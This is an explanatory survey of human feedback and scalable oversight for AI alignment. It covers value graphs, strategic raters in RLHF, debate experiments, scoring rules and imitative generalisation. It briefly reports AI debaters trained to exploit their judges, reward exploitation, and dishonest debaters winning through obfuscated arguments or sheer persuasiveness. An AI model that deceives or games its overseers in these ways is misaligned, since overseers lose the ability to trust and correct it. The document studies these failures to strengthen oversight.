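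The researchers then had to decide which values should guide the chatbot. GPT-4 wrote stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows, each tied to a context such as advising someone in distress. To find the best values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally for ranking web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a high-ranking value. As more people took part, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top of this ranking, though it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

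About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not won. This is evidence that people would accept such a graph, but the study did not test whether a chatbot trained on it would behave well.

The votes are harder to interpret, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. People may have agreed with a well-told story rather than with the ranking of the values, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases. It would help to show other participants a story in which someone moves in the opposite direction. The researchers also report that the graph was coherent, with only one small loop of contradictory arrows. But there were few opportunities for contradictions, because the graph has only 100 arrows and its 85 values form 3,570 pairs.

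The graph also doesn't settle the dispute about abortion. People who disagree about whether abortion is wrong may still agree on how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many apparent conflicts disappear once people explain what they care about and in what context. A conflict remained in about 4% of cases, and they left these conflicts out of the graph, so the chatbot would have to use its own discretion.

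*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) had people discuss their reasons with each other. The study recruited 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Before each session, participants rated several conversations with a chatbot on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings. They then met for 90 minutes in eight groups of four to six with a professional moderator, and rated each conversation again in private after discussing it.

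In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship, and the chatbot replied that the user was "no longer considered underprivileged" because of five years of work in industry. A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge this and told the user where to get help. A low score would have shown that the reply was bad, but not what was wrong with it.

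Two of the researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what people had said. The researchers then compared them with the rules developers had written for three chatbots of that period. Between 31% and 73% of the developers' rules were about avoiding harm, compared with 11% of the participants' rules. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the participants' rules and at most 4% of the developers'.

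We shouldn't conclude that participants cared less about harm, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conversations and avoided very toxic ones. People therefore had little reason to ask for a rule against, say, helping someone build a weapon. The number of rules on a topic is also a poor measure of its importance. The study does show that people can raise concerns developers have overlooked. Its analysis covers the rules, not the change in ratings, so it doesn't show whether discussion made people's judgements more accurate.

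Bergman and colleagues didn't ask the groups to reach a consensus. All four groups wanted factual accuracy, but some rules came from only one, such as the Latino participants' rule against the term "illegal aliens". Some rules also conflict, as when avoiding harm makes a chatbot less helpful. These differences aren't necessarily mistakes, so someone still has to decide which rule comes first. The researchers suggest talking further with the communities or deferring to others, including experts when a community's wishes conflict with human rights.

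### Raters who try to steer the model

All these methods work better when answers are honest, but some people may lie to influence what the model does. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), recent research on updating models with fresh feedback usually assumes that the feedback is truthful.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that explains why raters can gain by lying. When raters differ in ways the reward model has no data on, standard RLHF in effect combines their answers by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A gets 8 points and B gets 7, so A wins. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to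 6 points and B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A.

Exaggeration also works when a system averages how much people value each response. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, here named Nora and Sam. Nora cares only about detail, and Sam cares only about warmth. Response A has some of both, while response B is more detailed but cold.

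| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Nora | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to Sam | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Value Nora claims | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average with Nora's claim | 0.25 | 0.375 |

If both are honest, the system chooses A. But if Nora pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, it chooses B, which is better for her and worth nothing to Sam. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when the other raters all have mild preferences, one rater who claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values can make the chosen response almost worthless to everyone. Maximising the welfare of the worst-off rater doesn't prevent manipulation either, because people can exaggerate how badly off they would be.

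A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses one such method, random dictatorship, in which the system picks a rater at random and does what that rater wants. The result can be very wasteful. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to the others, and all of them value an eleventh response at 0.99. Random dictatorship gives them an average value of 0.1, while the eleventh response would give them 0.99.

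Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method faces a similar limit. With k raters, such a method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average value, however much data it has. They derive this from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about voting. The limit applies to the worst case, and raters' interests usually overlap more than in this example.

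To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much each rater values each feature of a response, take the median for each feature, and optimise for a cautious estimate of the result. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both the average and the median are 1. If the last rater claims a weight of 100, the average rises to 20.4 but the median is still 1. Nobody gains from lying if the estimates are perfect. There may be a small incentive to lie when data is limited, but collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the most that anyone could gain.

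This guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The system must know which features matter, the total value must be the sum of the features' values, and the system must be able to change each feature without affecting the others. Nora and Sam's case breaks the last condition because they have only two responses to choose from. Much ordinary writing breaks it too, because adding detail makes a response longer.

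The method also costs accuracy. If raters are honest, the average value it achieves falls short of the best possible by at most roughly

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features, k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. (This leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour.) Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater makes 16 times as many comparisons.

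Even this formula is too optimistic when a minority has strong feelings, because the proof relies on the median and the average being nearly equal in a large group. If 60 raters in 100 give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40 give it −10, the median is 1 but the average is −3.4. Because the median ignores sincere strong feelings along with exaggeration, the method would favour a feature that does more harm than good overall. Recruiting more raters with the same split of opinion would not help.

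Payments are another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people pay for any loss their reports cause others. Nora would pay 0.5 for a lie that gains her 0.25, so she would tell the truth. But this requires putting a price on everyone's preferences, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

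These theorems don't show how often people lie. A contractor who rates answers to strangers' questions has little to gain from steering the model, and may not know how the company combines the ratings. People in a public consultation about abortion advice may care a great deal about the result. Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that asking about personal choices would make their method harder to manipulate, and found that participants who began with ideological answers felt as well represented as anyone else. But the researchers were only trying to guard against well-meaning people who repeat slogans, and someone who wants to steer the result could invent a personal story.

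## Giving raters help with what they cannot check alone

Honest, careful raters may still be unable to judge a model's work. Suppose a model writes 2,000 lines of payroll software and a rater has fifteen minutes to assess it. The program runs, but it underpays anyone who changes jobs in a leap year. Asking the rater twice, or asking five raters, would only measure more reliably how good the program looks. Research plans and long proofs pose the same problem. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, and most of their proposals use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems.

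### Critiques, divided work and debate

In the simplest proposal, a second model writes a **critique**. The rater receives the payroll program with a list of possible faults, such as "line 840 assumes that every year has 365 days", checks each one, then rates the program. This saves a lot of time if a fault is easier to check than to find. It fails if the critic misses the real fault or convinces the rater that an imaginary one is real.

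Developers can also **divide the cases** between people and an AI rater. The AI rater assesses every output and reports its confidence, and people assess only the outputs it is unsure about. Suppose it is confident about 70% of outputs and right about 95% of those, but right about only 60% of the rest. On its own, it is right 84.5% of the time. If people are right 80% of the time on every kind of output, giving them the uncertain cases raises overall accuracy to 90.5%. But the cases that are hard for the AI rater may also be hard for people. If people are right about only 55% of them, overall accuracy falls to 83%, which is worse than using the AI rater alone. In either case, people never see the AI rater's confident mistakes (3.5% of all outputs), and a model trained on these ratings could learn to produce more of them.

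The third proposal is **debate**, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question. They take turns arguing and attacking each other's arguments, and a human judge picks a winner. Training rewards the winner. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and the judge needs to follow only the points in dispute.

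### Trusting the assistant too much or too little

All three proposals depend on how people use the help. AISI asks whether people tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it uncritically, citing work by Bridgers and colleagues (2024) on assisted raters. A large experiment on checking AI suggestions found that the answer depends partly on the person.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, and the workers had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers chose the figures themselves to control the mistakes. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

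About a week earlier, 1,230 of these people had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who thought well of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Those who distrusted it rejected more of the correct ones but were more accurate overall.

That last result probably depends on how often the AI was wrong. In an invented example, a trusting rater misses 40% of wrong suggestions and rejects 10% of correct ones, while a distrustful rater misses 25% and rejects 20%. If four suggestions in seven are wrong, the trusting rater misjudges 27% of all suggestions and the distrustful rater 23%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the figures are about 12% and 20%. Hiring sceptics is therefore a good policy only if the assistant is often wrong. Beck and colleagues also measured attitudes without changing them, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy.

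Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they accepted more wrong figures than the others did. Their overall accuracy was no lower, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

Workers caught 82% of the wrong figures with slips such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required knowing the accounting rules. Reviewing a suggestion helped them least when they lacked the knowledge to check it, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to address.

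### Debates before human judges

The first trials of debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Workers did better when they also saw short extracts that a writer had selected to support each answer. Adding a written argument for each answer did not help them further.

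Neither argument responded to the other, so the same group added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen judges, chosen because they did well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each decision. The arguments and rebuttals again made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy. Because each rebuttal explained what was wrong with one argument, the study was also a small test of human-written critiques.

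Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used similar stories but did not let the judges read them. The debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story and had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right more often after a debate and needed fewer rounds to decide. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers.

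A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues did get good results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had a model write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. As before, the judges could not read the story but could see which quotations were genuine. The judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions.

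In these stories, judges had no reason to favour either answer beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. Judges had to rely on the AI systems' arguments because they could not read the scientific articles behind them.

The largest recent trial also concerned facts about the real world. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who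 chose correctly rose from 41% to 58%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, it went from 51% to 49%.

| Trial | Debaters | What judges could consult | Right after a debate | Right in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People | The story, for up to five minutes | 72% | 75% with extracts only |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Genuine quotations | 84% | 74% with a lone adviser |
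| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Genuine quotations | 78% | 80% with a lone adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 Turbo | Genuine quotations | 88% | 78% with a lone adviser, 60% with no help |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Only the arguments | 58% | 49% with a lone adviser |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Guessing would get 50% right, so people who start at 41% can improve a good deal just by becoming unsure. The percentages imply that about 92 people took part in the basic version, and with so few, 58% is not clearly better than guessing or than the 49% in the comparison group. However, in another group that read the same kind of debate, 63% were right after reading it, which guessing is unlikely to explain. A group discussion afterward did not improve their accuracy further. Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves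 and did not have experts in each field check them.

### Why the results differ

Debate seems to help most when debaters can give judges information they could not otherwise get. In the trials by Parrish and colleagues, judges could search the story themselves, and reading the arguments left them less time to do so. In the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, judges began with almost no information, so even a few good quotations helped a lot.

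Some of the improvement may therefore come from the quotations rather than the arguing. Quotations alone raised accuracy in the first trial by Parrish and colleagues. Neither later study gave human judges both sides' quotations without arguments. The comparison with a lone adviser is an imperfect substitute because those judges saw only the quotations that suited one side. A trial that gave some judges only the quotations from both sides could show how much the arguing contributes.

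Judges may also need debaters who are better at the task than they are. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters could classify answers more accurately than the judge. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used AI judges and found that debate helped little when the debaters had no extra information. It could do harm if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

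Human time is expensive, so some developers want AI models to judge debates instead. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debates and could be misled by them.

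The debaters' skill also matters. In the trial by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 often repeated itself, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already appeared. Khan and colleagues, using an AI judge, found that verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. This is the best evidence that persuasive ability can help a judge when the debater faces an opponent. But the models had all been trained with RLHF, which may have made them better at defending true answers than false ones.

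The lone adviser is also a weak baseline, because it argues for the wrong answer half of the time, and most AI assistants are right more often than that on questions like these. The ten-point gap in two of the trials is an estimate of how much debate helps compared with an adviser that may be trying to mislead, and the gain over an ordinary assistant could be smaller.

Some mistakes look preventable. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim, so requiring a second round might help. When judges consulted a single adviser instead, the most common problem, found in 52% of wrong verdicts, was that the judge never got a dishonest adviser to reveal the crucial passage. A more skilful adviser would make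 this problem worse.

Developers can also set aside verdicts that judges are unsure of. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. This worked less well for Carro and colleagues, who kept only 28% of the verdicts at a confidence threshold of 85 out of 100 and reached 75% accuracy.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers prompted to debate. Training models to win debates is a harder test, because it rewards any trick that works on the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did this with AI judges. Wells and colleagues found that the training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained by debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained in the ordinary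 way on an AI's ratings.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest side showing the judge where the other side went wrong, and sometimes it can't. Suppose a model claims that a bridge design is safe and supports this with 100 calculations, one of which contains an error. Its opponent has good reason to think the bridge would collapse, but can't find the error. The first model may not know where the error is either. When the judge asks which calculation is wrong, the honest opponent can only guess, with a 1 in 100 chance of being right.

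Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments at OpenAI with human debaters, and called such cases *obfuscated arguments*. Judges have no good policy for them. If judges accept every argument in which the opponent can't locate a flaw, liars will make their arguments long and complicated, but rejecting all such arguments would also throw out long ones that are correct.

Debaters in the experiments also used a simpler trick, which was to use an ambiguous word and change its meaning when challenged. Barnes and Christiano proposed *cross-examination* to prevent this. The opponent questions a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate, which doesn't know what objection is coming and so can't adjust its answer to fit. AISI points out that researchers can't fully reproduce this with human debaters, since nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind.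 Cross-examination would not solve the bridge problem, because a debater who doesn't know where the error is can't reveal it when questioned.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* to address obfuscated arguments. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

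The estimator no longer has to find the error. It can give each of the 100 calculations a 99% chance of being right and still give the conclusion a much lower probability, because if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which is difficult if it can't locate the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. A dishonest debater therefore can't win merely by making the flaw in its argument take too much computation to find. The main assumption is *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The bridge argument is not stable even if every calculation is right, since lowering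 each probability from 100% to 99% cuts the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. An honest prover would need a more stable argument, perhaps one that reaches the same result by several independent methods.

Some true claims may have no stable argument that people could follow, and the theorem does not help with those claims. AISI accepts that researchers may be unable to prove that their methods are stable, and its list of remaining work includes a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants. The judge must also be right about the small claims at the end of the debate. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that shows systematic mistakes by judges could let a dishonest debater win.

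### Persuasion by AI systems

Judges will also face AI debaters that are more persuasive than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 text conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's mind, mostly about British political issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved opinions an average of 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

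The participants heard only one side, so the study is more like an AI system explaining to a rater why its own work deserves approval than like a debate. It strengthens the case for also giving the rater an opponent's reply. Political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, so we can't use the size of the change to estimate how often people would be misled about whether a program works. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that helps little in training, which uses the rater's verdict immediately.

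The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the quantity of information they provide. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Debate trials already limit length, to 150 words per turn in the study by Khan and colleagues and 100 in the one by Carro and colleagues. Such limits are easy to impose and probably worth keeping, though they restrain the honest debater as much as the dishonest one.

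People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI systems arguing for true and false answers were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answer. False arguments did worse only with people who were already confident in the true answer. Raters who can't check an answer will mostly lack that confidence, so they can't rely on the truth sounding more convincing.

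A debate therefore needs to contain something the judge can verify. Khan and colleagues say that without the marked quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. They suggest simulations as evidence in debates about mathematics, and experimental data in debates about physics. For the payroll program, the critic could supply the record of an employee who changed jobs in a leap year, and the rater could run the program on that record and compare the payment with the contract.

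## Eliciting people's beliefs and priors

A rater can test payroll software by running it on a known case, but many important claims allow no such test. Suppose a trial has shown that a drug is safe for 10,000 adults, and someone asks an AI system whether the same dose is safe for children. "Safe for everyone" and "safe only for adults" both fit the trial perfectly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how much the trial helps to choose between them:

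odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence under the first claim / its probability under the second)

Both claims predict the same results in adults, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, even if another 10,000 adults are tested. A doctor asked about children would answer from her prior, which includes the knowledge that children's bodies process many drugs differently. An AI system trained only on the trial would also give an answer, but unless developers supply a prior, that answer depends on the design of the network and the details of its training.

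### Rewarding honest probabilities

Beliefs are easiest to elicit when they are about something that will later become known, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. People may still exaggerate to seem decisive, or hedge to avoid blame. A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

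Suppose Amina believes there is a 70% chance of rain and reports a probability of r. Her expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

The last term is zero only if r is 0.7, so she does best by being honest. Reporting 50% or 90% raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, and reporting 100% raises it to 0.30. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were simply the gap, Amina's expected penalty would be 0.42 for being honest and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

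The incentive to be honest is weak when the lie is small. Reporting 80% would lower Amina's expected score by only 0.01, or a penny if each point is worth £1. A prize for the best forecaster can also remove the incentive, because someone who has to beat everyone else may gain by taking risks.

Developers could use the Brier score to get honest confidence ratings from raters by mixing in some items with known answers and scoring raters' confidence on those. A rater who can't tell which items are scored has a reason to be honest about all of them. But items with known answers may be easier than the rest, and someone who is well calibrated on easy items may be overconfident on hard ones.

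### Questions whose answers nobody will know

Nobody can look up whether a rater sincerely found a response disrespectful. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a scoring method for such questions. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

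*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains why this rewards honesty, with the example of asking people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have tend to think it is more common than other people do. Suppose they put it at 40%, everyone else puts it at 20%, and both groups know about this difference. Omar has exaggerated his deductions. He expects 40% of people to answer "yes", but he knows that most of the others will predict less, which brings the average prediction down to about 26.4%. Because he expects "yes" to be more common than predicted, he expects it to score 0.42, compared with −0.17 for "no". Someone who hasn't exaggerated expects −0.14 for "yes" and 0.06 for "no", so both expect to score higher by telling the truth. A system that rewarded the most popular answer would encourage Omar to lie,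 because he thinks he is in the minority.

The method relies on people treating their own answer as evidence about other people's, and there is good support for the idea that they do. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates of how many others would do it. But the proof also assumes a large sample in which everyone starts with the same prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, and Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets these conditions. They also point out that honesty is not the only stable outcome. If everyone gave the opposite of their true answer and expected others to do the same, they would get the same scores as if everyone were honest.

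To test the method, they showed people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Some participants also earned money for every item they claimed to recognise.

| Experiment | Payment for each item claimed | Invented items claimed without the truth serum | Invented items claimed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (133 people) | None | 20% | 14% |
| First | 10 cents | 42% | 14% |
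| Second (117 people) | None | 24% | 13% |
| Second | 25 cents | 55% | 16% |

People scored by the truth serum still recognised about as many real items as the unpaid control groups. In the first experiment, the researchers told them that the scoring rewarded honesty, which alone might have changed their behaviour. In a third experiment, the researchers gave 27 people no explanation and only showed them their earnings after each item. These people claimed to recognise fewer invented items as they went along, but their overall rate of 19% was a smaller improvement.

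The truth serum rewards sincere answers, which may be wrong. Even with it, 54% of people in the second experiment claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented term that looks like "interjection". Its scores also depend on how everyone else behaves. In the first experiment, people who earned 10 cents per item without the truth serum claimed to recognise invented items more often than they predicted others would, so the formula would have rewarded those claims. Developers therefore can't apply it to existing ratings and assume that the high scorers were honest. It also doesn't deter dishonesty by a rater who would gain more from steering the model than from the payment.

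MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* describes projects that apply the method to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed using the same comparison to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Suppose 65% of raters approve a faulty program and expect 80% of raters to approve it. The other 35% have found the fault but know it is easy to miss, so they expect 70% to approve. On average, raters predict that 23.5% will reject the program, but 35% do. The method selects rejection because it is more common than predicted. This could correct a mistake that a majority vote would confirm, but only if some raters have noticed the mistake and know that others will miss it.

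### Priors that people cannot state

Scoring rules only work on stated answers, but people can't put many of their priors into words or numbers. Someone who recognises a giraffe at a glance could not list the probability of every shape a giraffe might have. Psychologists instead infer such priors from what people do.

One method, *iterated learning*, arranges people in a chain. The first person sees some examples, guesses the rule behind them and produces new examples for the next person to learn from. In *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, Griffiths and Kalish proved that if everyone has the same prior and reasons by Bayes' rule, the guesses eventually follow that prior, whatever the first person saw.

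Suppose learners of an invented language start out 80% sure that its plurals are regular. Each learner after the first hears one plural from the previous learner. Whichever rule a speaker has learned, 10% of their plurals fit the other rule. The first learner hears an irregular plural, which lowers the probability they give the regular rule to 31%. If learners adopt each rule with the probability they give it, the regular rule will be adopted by 31% of first learners, 54% of second learners, 66% of third learners and 73% of fourth learners, and the share keeps rising towards 80%. If the first learner hears a regular plural instead, the share starts at 97% and falls towards 80%. The share approaches 80% in both cases because every learner applies the same prior, while the first plural has less influence at each step.

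Psychologists tested this with 288 students in 32 chains of nine. Each student learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, then made predictions that became the next student's examples. The first student in each chain saw a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Within a few steps, 28 of the chains had settled on a rising line, the pattern earlier research had suggested people expect.

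The proof depends on how people choose between rules. If the language learners always adopted the rule they thought more likely, the share using the regular rule would settle at 50% instead of 80%. With a prior of 95%, the share would settle at 100%. A researcher who was wrong about how people choose would therefore infer the wrong prior.

In the second method, a person repeatedly chooses between two items. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths showed people two shapes and asked which one belonged to a category, such as giraffes. The chosen shape stayed, and a slightly different one replaced the other. The chosen shapes form a chain. Suppose people think shape A is three times as likely as shape B to be a giraffe, and they choose A over B 75% of the time. A chain with only these two shapes is three times as likely to move from B to A as from A to B, so in the long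 run it spends three times as long at A. With many shapes, the time spent at each one reflects how probable the person thinks it is.

This is the Boltzmann model with the logarithm of the probability as the reward, so researchers again need to know β. If they assume that β is 1 when it is really 4, a bell-shaped prior will look half as wide as it is, and the person will seem more certain than they are.

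To check the method against a known answer, Sanborn and Griffiths trained people to recognise fish-farm fish by their height. They excluded 10 of the 50 participants, mostly because their chains had not converged. For the other 40, the average height recovered from their choices closely matched the training, but the spread tended to be too wide. In a second test, one person's choices among stick figures with nine adjustable features produced recognisable giraffes, horses, cats and dogs. The fish test took about 240 choices per person to recover a prior about a single number, so the method could not cover everything people assume about the world.

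### The same chains with language models

Iterated learning also works on language models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4 on several topics, including lifespans. They gave it a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then picked a new age at random between 1 and that answer and asked again. They ran 100 such chains of 12 steps for each topic. The recovered priors looked much like those found in people, though the researchers had to compare charts by eye.

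In one experiment, GPT-4 saw how many heads came up in ten coin flips and predicted how many would come up in another 100. Its prediction set the coin's bias for the next ten flips, and the cycle repeated. Strangely, most chains of predictions ended with a coin that almost always landed heads or almost always landed tails, as in similar experiments with people.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer an explanation in which the model uses no prior and simply repeats the proportion it saw. After 7 heads in 10, for example, it predicts 70 in 100. The number of heads then drifts by chance from one set of flips to the next, but once it reaches 0 or 10 it stays there. If the chains start with 7 heads in 10, 70% of them will end with a coin that always lands heads, and a researcher could easily mistake this result for the model's belief about coins.

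They therefore suggest starting the chains from different values. If the final results depend on the starting value, they don't reveal a prior. GPT-4o mini failed this test on coins, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results centred on a fair coin wherever the chains started. All six models passed on lifespans. The models, all from 2024, did not include the original GPT-4, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4's coin results were an artefact. People who just repeat proportions would produce the same pattern, so the human results need the same check.

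### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed a way for AI systems to use human priors without anyone measuring them. Barnes renamed the proposal in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* and gave an example. Suppose developers want to label photos of dogs by breed. In the photos already labelled, every husky is standing on snow. Some of the new photos show huskies on grass, and the people available to label them can't identify the breeds.

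In ordinary training, a network learns from labelled photos and then labels new ones. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a photo with a lot of white in its lower half" may fit the labelled photos equally well. Which one the network learns depends on its own prior, meaning the rules that its design and training method make easiest to find. It may learn the second rule, which in effect detects snow, and then mislabel every husky on grass.

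Imitative generalisation instead searches for a text z, here a set of written instructions for recognising breeds, that maximises

log P_human(z) + log P_human(labels given the photos and z)

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions before they see the labelled photos. The second measures how probable the correct labels would seem to someone who accepted the instructions. Suppose people give the wolf rule a prior of 1 in 100 and the snow rule a prior of 1 in a million, and each rule gives every photo's correct label a probability of 95%. The second terms are then equal, and the wolf rule scores higher by ln(10,000), or about 9.2.

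People could not assess every candidate text against every photo, so they answer a sample of the questions, usually by saying which of two texts or labels is more plausible, and models learn to imitate their answers. The search for z uses these models, and developers keep retraining them as z changes. When the search ends, people use z to label a random sample of the new photos. For example, someone who sees a husky on grass can read the description in z and recognise the dog as a husky. A final model learns to imitate these labels and labels the remaining photos.

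The final model still has a prior, but it only has to extend people's labels to more photos from the same collection. People handle the step from snow to grass, where a network's prior could do the most damage. Barnes hopes to do the same for questions that people can't answer unaided, such as whether an AI system's plan would have serious side effects. If developers train a model only on questions people can answer, it may learn to give the answer a person would give even when it has better information. A good z would give people that information too.

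### Obstacles to a good z

Written instructions may be far too long to read. Barnes imagines a blind person trying to label photos by following written calculations on every pixel, and doubts that text could efficiently convey how proteins fold. Christiano suggested that z could be an entire library that another model writes piece by piece, with debaters quoting the passages that matter. He later became less optimistic, and expected z to be about as large as the network it replaces and to look much like the network's internal numbers.

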